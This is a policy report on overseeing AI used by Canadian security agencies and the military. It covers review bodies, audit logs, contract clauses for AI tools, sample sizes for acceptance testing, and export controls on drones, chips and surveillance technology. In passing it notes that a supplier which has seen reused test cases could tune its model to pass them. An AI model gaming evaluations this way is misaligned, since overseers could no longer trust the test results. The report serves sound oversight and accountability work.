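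When the Privacy Commissioner investigates a complaint, he can compel testimony and examine any record a federal institution holds, except cabinet confidences. His mandate covers only personal information, so he could ask why a face-matching tool holds somebody's photograph, but not whether a drone can distinguish a truck from a rocket launcher. Institutions can also reject his findings, as the RCMP did over Clearview.

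No outside body has clear responsibility for military AI unrelated to national security and intelligence. NSIRA reviews military intelligence. According to Global News' *Spy watchdog flags privacy risk from military's online intelligence activities*, it found in November 2026 that the military may lawfully collect publicly available information online, but does not systematically record how this collection relates to an approved operation. A tool that uses intelligence to rank targets would arguably fall within NSIRA's mandate too, but software that steers a drone in its final seconds of flight probably would not.

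Other bodies cover parts of this gap, but none routinely examines how soldiers used AI in a particular attack. The Auditor General can check whether the department bought and tested the drone properly, and the department has its own internal auditors. The House of Commons defence committee can question generals, but its members ordinarily lack access to classified information. Military police can investigate a suspected crime, but most mistakes with software are not crimes.

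### NSIRA's review of AI

In December 2025 NSIRA announced a review of how the security agencies define, use and oversee AI. Its chair, former Supreme Court judge Marie Deschamps, told ministers and agency heads in a letter that reviewers might ask for documents, interviews and access to systems, according to CityNews' *Spy watchdog reviewing Canadian security agencies’ use of artificial intelligence* (2026). The letter also went to bodies not usually associated with national security, including the Canadian Food Inspection Agency. NSIRA's *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025) lists the review as in progress and contains no findings.

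Deschamps added that the review might include "independent inspections of some technical systems". The inspections could be the most valuable part of the review, because the staff who brief NSIRA may not know how often their tools are wrong. For example, inspectors could run a translation tool on messages they had already translated and count its mistakes.

### Reconstructing one decision

To see what a reviewer would need, suppose CSIS is screening a man who has applied for permanent residence. An analyst uses a language model to translate and summarise 300 of his messages. The model's summary wrongly describes him as raising money for an armed group, when he was collecting for a cousin's funeral. The analyst approves the summary, CSIS passes the claim on, and the immigration department refuses the application. A year later, NSIRA selects the file for review. The case is invented, but CSIS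 planned to test these kinds of tool.

| Record | What the log shows | What the reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A March release, since replaced | Whether that version makes the same error again |
| Prompt or query | A request to list any support for the group | Whether the wording encouraged a suspicious reading |
| Data sources | 300 messages, their dates and how CSIS obtained them | Whether CSIS could lawfully use them and whether any were missing |
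| Output | The exact summary | Whether it matches the original messages |
| Human action | Approved without changes, no originals opened | Whether anyone verified the claim |
| Time spent | Two minutes | Whether there was time for a proper check |

CSIS would have to save the output itself, because a language model can answer the same query differently and might not repeat a mistake. Recording how long an analyst spends on a summary is useful but can mislead. Two minutes is clearly too short to read 300 messages, but an analyst who leaves the summary open over lunch will appear to have studied it for an hour. The log should therefore also record which original messages the analyst opened.

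With these records, the reviewer could establish that the model misread a phrase, that the query was limited to incriminating evidence and that nobody checked the result. CSIS could then correct the man's file and search its logs for other people whose messages went through the same version of the model. Without the logs, NSIRA might help one applicant and never learn about the others.

A military log would need the same records, plus the age of the data used to identify each target. After a strike like the reported one on the Iranian school, investigators could see whether the data was out of date and whether the software had warned the officer who approved the attack.

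Agencies do not always keep even ordinary records. CityNews reports that poor record-keeping at Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, prevented NSIRA from assessing whether the department had followed the law on sharing information that could lead to torture.

Detailed logs create a privacy risk because they are another store of sensitive information, and they conflict with rules that require agencies to delete data about innocent people quickly. An agency could delete the content and keep a digital fingerprint that shows which file the model used, but a reviewer could no longer compare the model's summary with the original. A reasonable compromise would be to keep full records when the model's output contributed to action against someone, and only basic details when it did not.

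### Which reforms would help most

The Treasury Board could narrow the directive's national security exclusion without going to Parliament. Its secretariat is already reviewing the policy set that contains the exclusion, according to the secretariat's *Guideline on Service and Digital*. The simplest reform would turn the guide's advice into a rule. An agency would have to follow the directive unless it recorded a national security reason for each part it skipped and sent those reasons to NSIRA. The secretariat would also have to change the list of eligible experts for Level IV systems because it includes CSE staff, who could hardly give an independent opinion on a CSE tool.

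Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told a parliamentary committee that national security systems would need additional provisions (openparliament.ca). Weapons and targeting systems especially need them, because the current questionnaire is about fairness to people who deal with a government office. National Defence would need a different questionnaire that asks about error rates, nearby civilians and what happens when communications fail. The Chief of the Defence Staff could order the forces to use it.

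A classified register of the security agencies' AI tools would help NSIRA and NSICOP find the systems they need to examine. The agencies would list every tool in it and publish a summary by purpose, such as translation, malware detection or face matching. In 2024 a federal advisory group asked the agencies to publish detailed descriptions of their current and planned uses of AI. CSIS and CSE replied that their security mandates limited what they could disclose. The public summary could leave out sensitive details.

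The United States has already published more than this about some of its intelligence units. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General audited AI in the intelligence work of the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). It disclosed that the FBI had inventoried its AI uses and that the DEA's intelligence office relied on a partner agency for its only AI tool. A Canadian register would still depend on the agencies to report everything, so the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency would need to check it against their purchasing records and networks.

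NSIRA also needs enough people who can test AI, since a right to inspect a system is little use without them. An Australian intelligence review recommended a panel of technology advisers for oversight bodies. A commentator in The Strategist welcomed the idea but would have preferred a single panel that also served the intelligence agencies. Sharing advisers would save money, but the advisers might then review tools they had helped design. NSIRA would do better to employ its own engineers and borrow specialists from the Canadian AI Safety Institute for particular tests.

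Binding orders are the most contentious option. ICLMG wants an independent regulator to enforce AI rules, with a head approved by both houses of Parliament. If NSIRA could permanently shut down an intelligence tool, unelected reviewers would make operational decisions, and a mistaken order could leave an agency without the tool in an emergency. But an agency can now keep using a tool that NSIRA considers unlawful.

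Parliament could instead let NSIRA suspend a tool for 30 days if it finds serious illegality, unless the minister overrides the suspension in writing and informs NSICOP. The minister would keep control but could not quietly ignore the finding. This would require legislation, and the mandatory review of the 2019 national security law that created NSIRA is an obvious occasion for it. The government is late in starting that review, according to Global News' *Liberals blow past deadline to review major national security law*.

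If Canada can adopt only one of these reforms soon, it should choose logging. Parliament can strengthen reviewers' powers later, but even then reviewers could not recover records that an agency never made.

### Allies, cost and delay

Allies usually share intelligence on condition that the recipient does not publish it or pass it on without permission. NSIRA can see what a Canadian agency received, but it cannot demand the logs of the American or British software that produced it. If an ally's model wrote the summary of the applicant's messages, the Canadian records would begin with that summary. The analyst could ask for the originals, but the ally might refuse, and CSIS would then have to decide whether to use an unverifiable summary against the applicant.

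Extra checks also cost money and take time. Lloyd (2026) argues in *Aligning Canadas Policy Architecture with DIS* that policy friction, more than any lack of innovation, holds back Canadian founders who want to supply the Canadian Armed Forces. Another assessment would add to that friction, particularly for small companies. The government could reduce the added work by letting departments share assessments of the same product and by having the software create its logs automatically. It should ask for logging before it buys a system, because adding logging later usually costs more.

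Delay is harder to fix. The Intelligence Commissioner approves some CSIS and CSE activities in advance, but most independent review of the intelligence agencies happens after the fact, often years later. NSIRA's report on information-sharing in 2023 became public only in July 2026. In that time, an agency could replace its AI model several times, and a person it had wrongly flagged could still be dealing with the consequences.

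NSIRA could work faster if it had continuous access to the logs and sampled recent decisions every month. Canada could also require agencies to report serious AI errors to NSIRA within days, before the same mistake affects more people. Even then, review would come too late to stop a mistaken military strike, though it could help prevent later ones.

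## Conditions in government contracts

Canada can use purchase contracts to require logs, tests and limits on use, without new legislation. How much of this the government can secure depends largely on how many suppliers it can choose from and how urgently it needs the product.

### Who buys defence AI

Three departments have traditionally shared defence purchasing. DND decides what the forces need, Public Services and Procurement Canada (PSPC) runs the purchase, and ISED negotiates benefits for Canadian industry. The Government of Canada's *Canada's Defence Industrial Strategy* (February 2026) blames this division for slow responses to urgent military needs. The government had created the Defence Investment Agency within PSPC in October 2025 to speed up purchasing. The agency began with purchases worth more than $100 million, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. It therefore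 handles submarines and aircraft that may contain AI, while PSPC and DND probably still buy most stand-alone software.

Under the strategy's "Build–Partner–Buy" framework, Canada builds equipment at home if it can, develops it with allies if it can't, and buys from abroad as a last resort. Canadian firms win 43 percent of defence contracts, according to Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* (2026), and the government wants to raise that share to 70 percent within a decade. The law firm Gowling WLG notes that AI is on the government's list of "key sovereign capabilities".

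The government promises to attach strong conditions to foreign purchases. The Defence Investment Agency describes these conditions as reinvestment in Canadian industry and "sovereign control over the operation and sustainment" of the equipment. In practice, sovereign control means that Canada can run and repair a system without the seller's permission, but it doesn't limit what Canadian forces do with the system.

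Bill C-40, which the government introduced on 6 October 2026, would turn the agency into a *Crown corporation*, a state-owned company that operates at arm's length from ministers. It would also extend defence purchasing law to national security. The bill was at second reading in mid-November, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-40 And The Future Of Defence Procurement In Canada* (2026). The bill would make competition the default but let the minister skip it if, in the minister's opinion, any of 13 exceptions applied, according to Gowling WLG's *A New Crown Corporation For A Changing Defence Sector* (2026).

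One exception covers "sensitive technology", which regulations would define later and could include most military AI. Another covers equipment that works with Canadian or allied systems. In *Analyzing the Defence Investment Agency Act*, Philippe Lagassé called the same exception in an earlier bill so vast that it arguably covered almost anything the others missed. It is also unclear whether the new corporation would have to hold competitions when it buys for itself.

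When suppliers compete for a contract, the government can score them on their logs and test results and reject the worst. A supplier that already knows it has the contract has less reason to accept safeguard clauses it finds inconvenient.

The World Trade Organization's procurement agreement requires open bidding for many government purchases, but lets a country depart from this to protect its essential security interests. In Canada, a senior official invokes this exception by signing a letter before the government awards the contract. The Canadian International Trade Tribunal, which hears complaints from losing bidders, must then dismiss any complaint about that purchase. The exception mostly makes the purchase less open, and Canada doesn't need it to impose safeguards, since trade rules generally allow technical requirements that treat foreign and domestic bidders alike.

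### The Cohere agreement and what is secret

In August 2025 two ministers signed a memorandum of understanding with Cohere to explore uses of AI across the public service, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025). BetaKit's *Feds sign new agreement with Cohere to explore AI uses within government* reports that the agreement is non-binding, and The Canadian Press' *Ottawa taps Cohere to work on use of AI in public service* (2025) notes that the government gave few details of what the company would do. Any enforceable safeguards would have to be in the contracts that follow.

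The government's investment in Cohere, worth up to $1.6 billion, has firmer terms. The company must create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada by 2030, spend at least $1.7 billion on computing infrastructure there and keep its headquarters in the country, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). Cohere also agreed to keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The published commitments do not limit military or surveillance uses. But the government will pay in stages and require regular progress reports, so it could still make a later payment depend on basic audit and testing terms if its agreement with Cohere allows it.

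Cohere's military work often comes through other companies. In October 2026 Thales, a French defence company, announced that its Canadian subsidiary had received an order to use Cohere's technology to maintain navy ships. Cohere and the German shipbuilder TKMS have also agreed to explore putting Cohere's models on submarines, according to BetaKit's *Cohere partners with German submarine maker in bid to get its AI*. The federal government has since chosen TKMS as its preferred supplier for the new submarine fleet. Calian, an Ottawa defence contractor, is evaluating Cohere's software for mission planning and decision support (Calian, 2026), which are closer to targeting than ship maintenance is.

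None of these announcements includes the contract terms. Federal departments publish basic details of most contracts worth more than $10,000, such as the supplier, the price and a short description, but not the full text. They can withhold even those details for security reasons. An outsider can therefore learn that the navy is using Cohere's technology, but not whether the navy can inspect the model or whether Thales has to report the model's errors.

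### The clauses, applied to an intelligence tool

Suppose the forces buy a language model that summarises 2,000 intelligence reports a day and ranks them by urgency. Analysts then read the top 100 in full. A PSPC official, the *contracting authority*, can enforce or change the terms of the contract. A DND official, the *technical authority*, judges whether the product works.

A contract could allow an AI tool to rank reports for reading but forbid the buyer from using the rankings to choose people or places to attack. The supplier would have to enforce this clause, but it could not see how the tool was used on a classified network. A supplier that did learn of a breach might keep quiet to protect its next contract. The rule would probably erode gradually as busy officers began to treat the names in the most urgent reports as a target list. Leaving out any connection between the tool and the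 targeting system would work better than a written ban, because somebody would have to ask for the connection to be added.

A human approval clause could require the software to hold each summary until an analyst has opened the original report. The technical authority could test this before DND pays. After that, commanders would have to make sure that analysts read what they open. An analyst with 100 reports in an eight-hour shift has less than five minutes for each, so some analysts would probably open reports without reading them.

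To support audits, the supplier would build in the logs that a reviewer needs and hand over its own test results. The government's standard audit clause mainly concerns costs and hours, so it might not cover how a model behaves. The Treasury Board's directive on automated decisions has a better rule, which requires departments that license proprietary software to keep the right to access and test it for audits and investigations. But the directive excludes national security systems, so DND would have to include that right in this contract.

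The technical authority would enforce the audit clause. NSIRA could also benefit from the clause, because it can see information that a department controls as well as information the department possesses. A supplier might refuse to open its model, claiming it is a trade secret. Gupta wants suppliers to hand over such records after a failure, and argues in Policy Options that the military should not deploy a system whose supplier can't do so.

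A clause on changes could require the supplier to give 30 days' notice of any update and keep the old version running until the new one passes DND's tests. The technical authority would enforce the clause by refusing to install untested updates. That is easy on the military's own servers but hard in the cloud, where a developer can change a model without changing its name. A supplier that built its product on another company's model may not know about the change either. Urgent security fixes can't wait 30 days, so the clause would need an exception, which suppliers might use for less urgent updates.

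The contract could require the supplier to keep the reports in Canada, not to train on them and to delete them when the contract ends. PSPC already clears companies to handle classified material and could inspect their facilities. But a US court can order an American company to hand over data it controls, even if the server is in Ottawa. Inspectors would also find it hard to prove that a particular report had not been used for training. Running the model on DND's own servers avoids most of these problems.

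A contract could require the supplier to report serious errors within 72 hours and let the contracting authority withhold payment if it didn't. On a closed network, though, the armed forces would usually discover an error first, and both sides might prefer to call it a user mistake to avoid having to explain a bad purchase. DND should therefore have to report serious errors too, with a copy of each report going to NSIRA.

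The last clause covers suspension and exit. Standard federal conditions let the contracting authority suspend work for up to 180 days or end the contract. Neither step switches off a copy already running on a military network, so the contract should name the officer who must do that. Exit also fails if the forces can no longer work without the tool. The Pentagon took eight months to remove Claude, even though it has far more money and more suppliers than DND. To stop using a tool, DND would need its data in a format that another product can read, and analysts who still know how to sort reports by hand.

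### How many tests are enough?

DND might accept the tool only if fewer than 1 percent of its summaries contain a serious error, such as presenting a rumour as a fact. Testers would pick reports at random and compare each summary with the original. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* independent cases without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence, testers need enough cases to bring that chance down to 5 percent at the highest error rate they want to rule out:

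$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

To show with 95 percent confidence that a tool's error rate is below 1 percent, testers need 299 cases without an error, and to show that it is below 0.1 percent, they need 2,995. If the tool makes an error, they need a larger sample to reach the same conclusion.

| Errors found | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% | Cases needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
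|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 299 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,300 |

A test that allows no errors will often reject good products. A tool with a true error rate of 0.5 percent, half the limit, would fail the 299-case test about 78 percent of the time. The same tool would fail a 628-case test that allows two errors about 61 percent of the time, and that test would protect the buyer just as well. DND should set the number of cases and permitted errors in advance, so that nobody keeps adding cases until the tool passes.

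With 2,000 reports a day, a serious-error rate of 1 percent means about 20 seriously wrong summaries daily, and even the stricter standard of 0.1 percent means about two.

The result also applies only to the version that DND tested. An update that improves summaries of Russian reports may make Arabic ones worse. If the supplier updates the model every month and DND uses 300 new cases each time, it needs 3,600 cases a year, which at half an hour each would take 1,800 hours, or about one analyst's working year. Testing to the 0.1 percent standard would take about ten analysts. DND could reuse old cases to check with less work whether anything has become worse, but a supplier that has seen them can tune the model to pass.

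Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a bad version will pass. A version with an error rate of exactly 1 percent has about a 5 percent chance of passing. If DND tested 12 such versions in a year, the chance that at least one would pass is about 46 percent.

The test cases may also differ from the reports that analysts receive in an operation. Suppose the tool makes serious errors in 0.2 percent of typed English reports and 5 percent of transcripts of intercepted calls. If only 5 percent of the test cases are transcripts, its error rate in the test is 0.44 percent, well within the limit. In a crisis, half the reports might be transcripts, and the rate would rise to 2.6 percent without any change to the software. The cases must also be independent. Ten reports about the same phone call may all trigger the same mistake, so they provide much less evidence than ten unrelated reports.

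Ranking needs its own test, because even a perfect summary is useless if the tool ranks the report too low for anyone to read it. If one report in 100 is urgent, a random sample of 300 contains only about three urgent ones. Testers would need about 300 urgent reports to show that the tool leaves fewer than 1 percent of urgent reports out of the top 100. To get that many, they would have to search about 30,000 random reports or use a file of past emergencies, which may not resemble the next one.

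A useful testing clause would therefore specify how DND chooses the cases as well as how many it needs. DND should draw them from recent reports, hide them from the supplier and report results internally for each language and type of source. It should also keep checking after the tool goes into service. Ten live summaries a day would take about five hours to check and provide 300 new cases in a month.

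### Where contract terms stop

A contract binds only the parties that sign it. If analysts relied on a bad summary from an AI tool and the forces bombed the wrong house, the family inside would have no claim under DND's contract with the supplier. DND's terms also wouldn't apply if CSIS bought the same tool under a separate contract.

The contracting authority can also agree to drop a term, such as a testing requirement, or not enforce it, without telling Parliament. Bill C-40 could reduce scrutiny further. The new Crown corporation could run many projects within a $1 billion limit without Parliament approving each one, according to McMillan's *Supply And Command* (2026). BetaKit's *Feds say moving defence procurement to Crown corp will make it* reports that the corporation would also fall outside the mandate of the Procurement Ombud, who handles suppliers' complaints. Defence Minister David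 McGuinty replied that DND would still answer to the Treasury Board and parliamentary committees. Ministers would also keep control of the corporation. Lagassé's *Defence Investment Incorporated* (2026) notes that under the bill it "must do as the Minister directs". A minister could use that power to require safeguards in every AI contract, or to remove them.

Off-the-shelf software often comes without special conditions because the seller offers it on standard licence terms. The Defence Investment Agency prefers off-the-shelf products where possible, since they are usually quicker to get. The federal government's standard conditions for larger contracts also let a contractor buy off-the-shelf items without permission. Under those conditions, most subcontracts must protect Canada at least as well as the main contract does, but subcontracts for off-the-shelf items are exempt. A company could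 therefore put an off-the-shelf language model inside a military product, and the audit rights DND negotiated might not apply to the model's developer.

The navy's arrangement has a similar weakness, because its contract is with Thales Canada and Cohere works under Thales. The navy can demand Cohere's test results only if Thales has obtained the right to them. The government could fix this by requiring suppliers to include its AI terms in their contracts with every company whose model they use, including sellers of off-the-shelf software. Bill C-40 might help, because it would give the minister broader powers to demand information, with penalties of up to $2 million per violation. But those powers seem designed mainly for checking costs, ownership and security.

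The Treasury Board could make waivers harder by requiring a minimum set of clauses in every defence and intelligence AI contract. Officials who left one out would have to record the reason and send it to the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA). Parliament would still have no vote, but a body outside the department would know about the omission.

### How Britain does it

Britain has rules for the AI its military buys that have no published equivalent in Canada. Under JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, a team that buys a model must meet the same requirements as a team that builds one. The buying team would struggle to do this without the supplier's help, so it has a reason to ask for evidence before it signs a contract.

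British purchasing is also more open. Since February 2025 the Procurement Act 2023 has generally required public bodies to publish the text of contracts worth more than £5 million. They can remove sensitive passages, and some defence and intelligence contracts are exempt, so the public probably won't see the terms that matter most for targeting. But a similar rule in Canada could reveal the audit and testing terms for less sensitive tools, such as ship maintenance software.

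JSP 936 is still an internal directive and doesn't bind American AI companies. According to War on the Rocks, British evaluators' access to those companies' models rests on "trust and goodwill", both of which are in short supply, and testing should be mandatory. A British team can refuse to buy a model it cannot test, but it may then have to do without the best one. Canada would face the same choice with less bargaining power.

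### Speed, suppliers and small firms

A basic test need not take long, which matters because some in the military will object that conditions slow rearmament. Canada has promised $81.8 billion for its forces, and its allies won't wait for legal disputes over log files. At half an hour per case, four analysts could finish 300 cases in about a week. The Defence Drone Initiative, a federal programme to buy Canadian drones, awarded its first contract in 50 days, according to Gowling WLG's *The North Is No Longer A Buffer* (2026), so a week of testing would add modestly even to a fast purchase. Proving an error rate below 0.1 percent would take the same team about nine weeks, a real delay, so DND should reserve that standard for tools whose mistakes could kill someone. In an emergency, officials could waive the test for 90 days, after which they would have to complete it or switch the tool off.

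The risk of deterring suppliers depends on who they are. Canada is a small customer for the biggest American developers, and some would rather lose the sale than let Canadian officials inspect their training data. DND could ask them for less, such as a fixed version of the model and permission to test it. Canadian firms have more to gain, because the Defence Industrial Strategy offers selected "strategic partners" research funding and contracts without competition. The government could make standard AI terms a condition of becoming a partner, and a company that hopes for years of government work would probably accept those terms.

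The most serious worry is about small firms, which make up 92 percent of Canada's defence companies. Ministers concede in the strategy that large contractors may be better able to manage complex procedures. A start-up with ten employees can't spend 1,500 hours checking 3,000 summaries, and it probably couldn't get the classified reports it would need to do so.

DND should therefore run and pay for the tests itself, perhaps with help from the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The results would also be more trustworthy than if suppliers tested their own products. Small firms would still have to build in logging and report changes, so the government should give them standard clauses and, if possible, free logging software. It should also drop most of the conditions for low-risk tools, such as DND's chatbot for questions about uniforms.

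## Controls on exports and on data shared with allies

When a Canadian company sells a targeting sensor or a surveillance tool abroad, the government's main safeguard is its power to refuse an export permit. No permit system covers the personal data and intelligence that Canadian agencies send to allies, even though allies' software can now do far more with that data than when the sharing began.

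### How a permit works

The *Export and Import Permits Act* forbids exporting anything on the Export Control List without a permit from the foreign minister. Most of the list comes from four international groups, of which the Wassenaar Arrangement matters most for AI. Its 42 member countries, including Russia, decide by consensus which weapons and dual-use products to control, so its list changes slowly. Since 2024 Canada has been adding its own items to the Export Control List in step with its allies.

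Suppose an Ontario company wants to sell infrared cameras for drones to a foreign air force. It applies online and describes the cameras, the buyer and the *end use*, meaning what the final recipient will do with them. Officials at Global Affairs Canada check the documents and may consult DND, Canadian embassies and human rights specialists. They aim to decide within 10 business days, or 40 if they consult outside their division.

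For military goods, the minister must apply criteria from the Arms Trade Treaty, which Canada joined in 2019. Global Affairs Canada's *Annual Report on Strategic Goods and Technologies* explains that the minister considers whether the export would undermine peace and security, and whether anyone could use it to commit or facilitate terrorism, organised crime, serious gender-based violence, or serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law. The minister must refuse the export if there is a "substantial risk" of any of these and no precaution would bring the risk below that level.

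The Act doesn't define "substantial risk". The department takes it to mean a direct and foreseeable risk that the specific item would lead to the harm. That works fairly well for rifles going to a unit with a record of killing civilians, but less well for software that matches faces at airport gates, because the police might connect the software to street cameras two years later. Officials could foresee that but might not call the risk direct.

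The Act also requires this test only for military goods. For dual-use products, which include most surveillance technology, the department applies the test as a matter of policy, so a government could relax it without Parliament's approval.

The department rarely refuses permits. In 2025 it issued 4,663 and denied 31 applications. At least four of the refusals, for buyers in China, Egypt and Kazakhstan, concerned sensors or lasers. Companies withdrew another 411 applications, some perhaps because they expected a refusal, so the number of denials may understate the effect of the controls. Nobody was convicted of breaking the Act that year.

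### What the list covers and what escapes it

The list covers military drones, targeting sensors and software specially designed for military use. It also covers many high-quality infrared cameras and the civilian drones that can fly longest beyond the operator's sight.

Since 2013 the Wassenaar list has included systems that deliver and control *intrusion software*, which secretly takes data from a phone or computer. It also includes equipment for monitoring internet traffic on a national scale, but only if it can extract and index what people send, search it by personal identifiers and map their relationships. Products designed to manage network quality are exempt, though some can also redirect or block an individual's traffic.

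The most advanced AI chips may be next. In April 2026 the government proposed controls on them and on some of the machines that make them, in Canada Gazette's *Order Amending the Export Control List* (2026). The consultation closed on 25 May, and Justice Canada's *Export Control List* did not yet include the new items the next day. Baker McKenzie's *Canada updates guide to export controls* (2026) gives the proposed threshold as a "Total Processing Performance" of 6,000. To calculate this, an exporter multiplies the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's published speeds give these results:

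| Chip | Speed × bits | Score | Permit needed? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| H100, a data-centre chip from 2022 | 1,979 × 8 | about 15,800 | Yes |
| A100, its predecessor from 2020 | 312 × 16 | about 5,000 | No |
| Jetson AGX Orin, the fastest of the Orin modules | 275 × 8 | at most 2,200 | No |

The proposed control is aimed at the computers that train and run large models. Software on a drone needs much less computing power, so the control would not have applied to the Jetson Orin module in the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. A threshold low enough to cover that module would also cover many gaming computers.

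Canada makes few of the listed products, and the government expects only 15 new permit applications in the first year. It mainly wants to stop smugglers from using Canada as a transit point and to reassure allies. Some of the companies and researchers it consulted worried that American firms might be unable to sell them advanced chips if Canada did not match its allies' controls.

Canada's export controls mostly don't cover access to AI models through the cloud. Global Affairs Canada's *Notice to exporters no 1159*, issued in November 2025, treats controlled technical data as exported if there is a "reasonable possibility" that someone outside Canada could examine it. A company can therefore store missile designs on a foreign server without a permit if strong encryption keeps everyone there from reading them. This rule is sensible for designs, but it doesn't address a foreign police force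 that pays to use a Canadian model over the internet. The police could send it intercepted messages and receive summaries without the model leaving Canada. Baker McKenzie's *Canada issues guidance on controlled technology and cloud computing* says substantive guidance on software sold as an online service is "noticeably absent".

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without going through its developer. Lavery's *Anatomy of AI projects from the vantage point of export controls* (2026) concludes that Canada's 2025 additions to the export control list do not target algorithms, models or data. The April 2026 proposal doesn't name models either. A model modified specially for targeting would probably count as military software, but most of the general-purpose models that Ottawa hopes to export could leave the country without a permit.

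In January 2025, the United States issued a rule to control exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it that May. A Canadian version would have limited value because export controls generally don't apply to technology in the public domain, and a buyer whom Canada turned away could download a capable open model from another country. Canada would do better to examine buyers and their intended uses.

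### The American exemption

Canadian companies can export most military goods to the United States without an individual permit. The exemption grew out of a 1956 defence production agreement, and the United States gives Canada similar treatment. Complete weapons such as tanks and missiles do need a permit, but a general permit issued in 2019 lets companies ship them without a risk assessment for each sale.

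Because of the exemption, nobody outside the industry knows the size of the trade. *The Ploughshares Monitor* (2026), published by the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, puts reported exports to all countries except the United States at $2.5 billion in 2024. It also cites industry findings that exports to the United States reached as much as $4.4 billion in 2022. PBI-Canada's *Human rights defenders and the Global Affairs Canada 2025 annual report* (2026) instead counts the $2.07 billion in contracts that a Crown corporation arranged with the Pentagon in fiscal 2025. That figure probably understates exports to the United States because it leaves out direct sales to American companies.

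Canada's reported military exports to countries other than the United States fell to $2.045 billion in 2025 because sales to Saudi Arabia dropped from $1.3 billion to $404 million. Sales to the other countries rose by more than a third. In its Defence Industrial Strategy, the government plans to increase military exports by 50 percent. Project Ploughshares estimates that the annual total could then approach or exceed $10 billion in peak years, and expects much of the growth to go to the United States. It also says the strategy mentions export controls only in passing, as something to streamline.

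A 2018 American sale of five armed Bell 407GX helicopters to Iraq shows how the exemption works. The sale included five MX-15DI turrets, which carry daylight and infrared cameras under aircraft and are made by L3Harris WESCAM in Hamilton, Ontario. The turrets could cross the border under the exemption. The US government then sold the finished helicopters directly to the Iraqi government through its Foreign Military Sales programme, and American officials decided whether Iraq was an acceptable customer and on what terms.

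If WESCAM had sold the same turrets directly to Baghdad, Canadian officials would have had to consider how Iraqi forces treated civilians. They might well have approved the sale, and Project Ploughshares does not report that Iraq misused these five turrets. But under the exemption, no Canadian had to consider the treatment of civilians at all. Canada also might not find out if Iraq later added software that picks out vehicles or people in the turrets' video.

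The exemption can also undercut Canada's policy. In September 2024, a Canadian Crown corporation signed a contract with the Pentagon to supply artillery propellant for Israel, although Canada had stopped approving direct exports that Israel could use in Gaza. Project Ploughshares says the government reportedly had Israel removed from the contract, but that it is unclear where the propellant went.

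The United States is loosening its controls on arms sales. In April 2025 President Trump rescinded a policy that aimed to prevent arms sales likely to facilitate violations of the law of war. In February 2026 he ordered officials to judge sales by how they support American defence production and strategy. Congress has not repealed the human rights limits in US arms statutes, but Canada is relying on American judgement while the US government gives less weight to the harm that Canadian law requires ministers to consider.

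### Bill C-233

Jenny Kwan, a New Democrat MP, introduced Bill C-233 in September 2025 to end the exemption. According to openparliament.ca's *An Act to amend the Export and Import Permits Act*, the bill would have banned exemptions based on destination, abolished general permits for arms and extended the rules to the parts and technology needed to assemble or use a weapon. It would also have required the minister, in some risky cases, to get a certificate from the importing country's government on how it would use the goods.

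The House of Commons defeated Bill C-233 on 11 March 2026 by 295 votes to 22, according to myparliament.ca. Fifteen Liberals voted for it against their own government, according to CBC News, as cited in PBI-Canada's *Canadian House of Commons vote defeats Bill C-233* (2026). The Conservatives and the Bloc Québécois voted against it.

Rob Oliphant, speaking for the government, denied that the exemption was a loophole and said it reflected decades of shared continental defence. He also pointed out that Britain, the European Union and Australia exempt more countries than Canada does. Kwan had noted earlier in the debate that the United States is one of two NATO members, out of 32, that are not parties to the Arms Trade Treaty. That weakens Oliphant's comparison, because an exemption carries less risk when both countries apply the same test.

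Mona Fortier, also speaking for the government, said the bill could make Canada regulate "nuts and bolts" and require certificates that most countries do not issue for private buyers. The bill's wording on parts was broad, but her objection to certificates was weaker because the bill required them only where they would sufficiently reduce a substantial risk.

Conservative MP Michael Chong warned that the bill could stop shipments of Canadian parts for the F-35 fighter, including tail assemblies from Winnipeg, and push defence companies to move to the United States. His concern was reasonable, even though requiring a permit is not the same as banning a sale. The finished jets go to several countries, and Canada could not easily approve a tail for an American jet while refusing an identical one for an Israeli jet.

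Simon-Pierre Savard-Tremblay of the Bloc thought that American companies would buy elsewhere. He also wanted to leave refusals to the government's discretion, so that it could threaten to halt exports in negotiations. But the exemption makes that threat harder to use, since officials don't have a full record of what Canada is sending.

Ending the exemption completely would also create a lot of paperwork. Companies submitted 3,492 applications for military goods in 2025, when reported exports were about $2 billion. If $4.4 billion in American trade produced applications at the same rate, the department would receive about 7,500 more, which would more than double its total workload. This estimate is crude because one permit can cover many shipments.

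A narrower rule could avoid most of these problems. Canada already requires individual permits for a few exports to the United States, such as prohibited firearms. Cabinet could extend that requirement to a short list of targeting sensors, armed drones, autonomy software and surveillance tools, but only when the exporter knows, or has been told, that the item is going on to a third country. Exporters would report other military shipments without waiting for approval. Parts for F-35s would stay off the permit list, which human rights groups would dislike, but Parliament would learn how large the trade is and where some of it ends up.

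The United States might still object, and it has plenty of economic leverage over Canada. But it could hardly call the principle unreasonable, because it routinely requires other countries to get its permission before they re-export American weapons.

### Spyware and other surveillance tools

Canadian companies have supplied surveillance technology as well as weapons parts. In 2018 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported that network equipment in Turkey was redirecting downloads of ordinary programs to copies containing spyware. It matched the equipment to products from Sandvine, a company in Waterloo, Ontario. Sandvine disputed the findings. In 2023 Citizen Lab concluded that a Sandvine device had helped aim Predator spyware at the phone of Ahmed Eltantawy, an Egyptian politician who planned to run for president.

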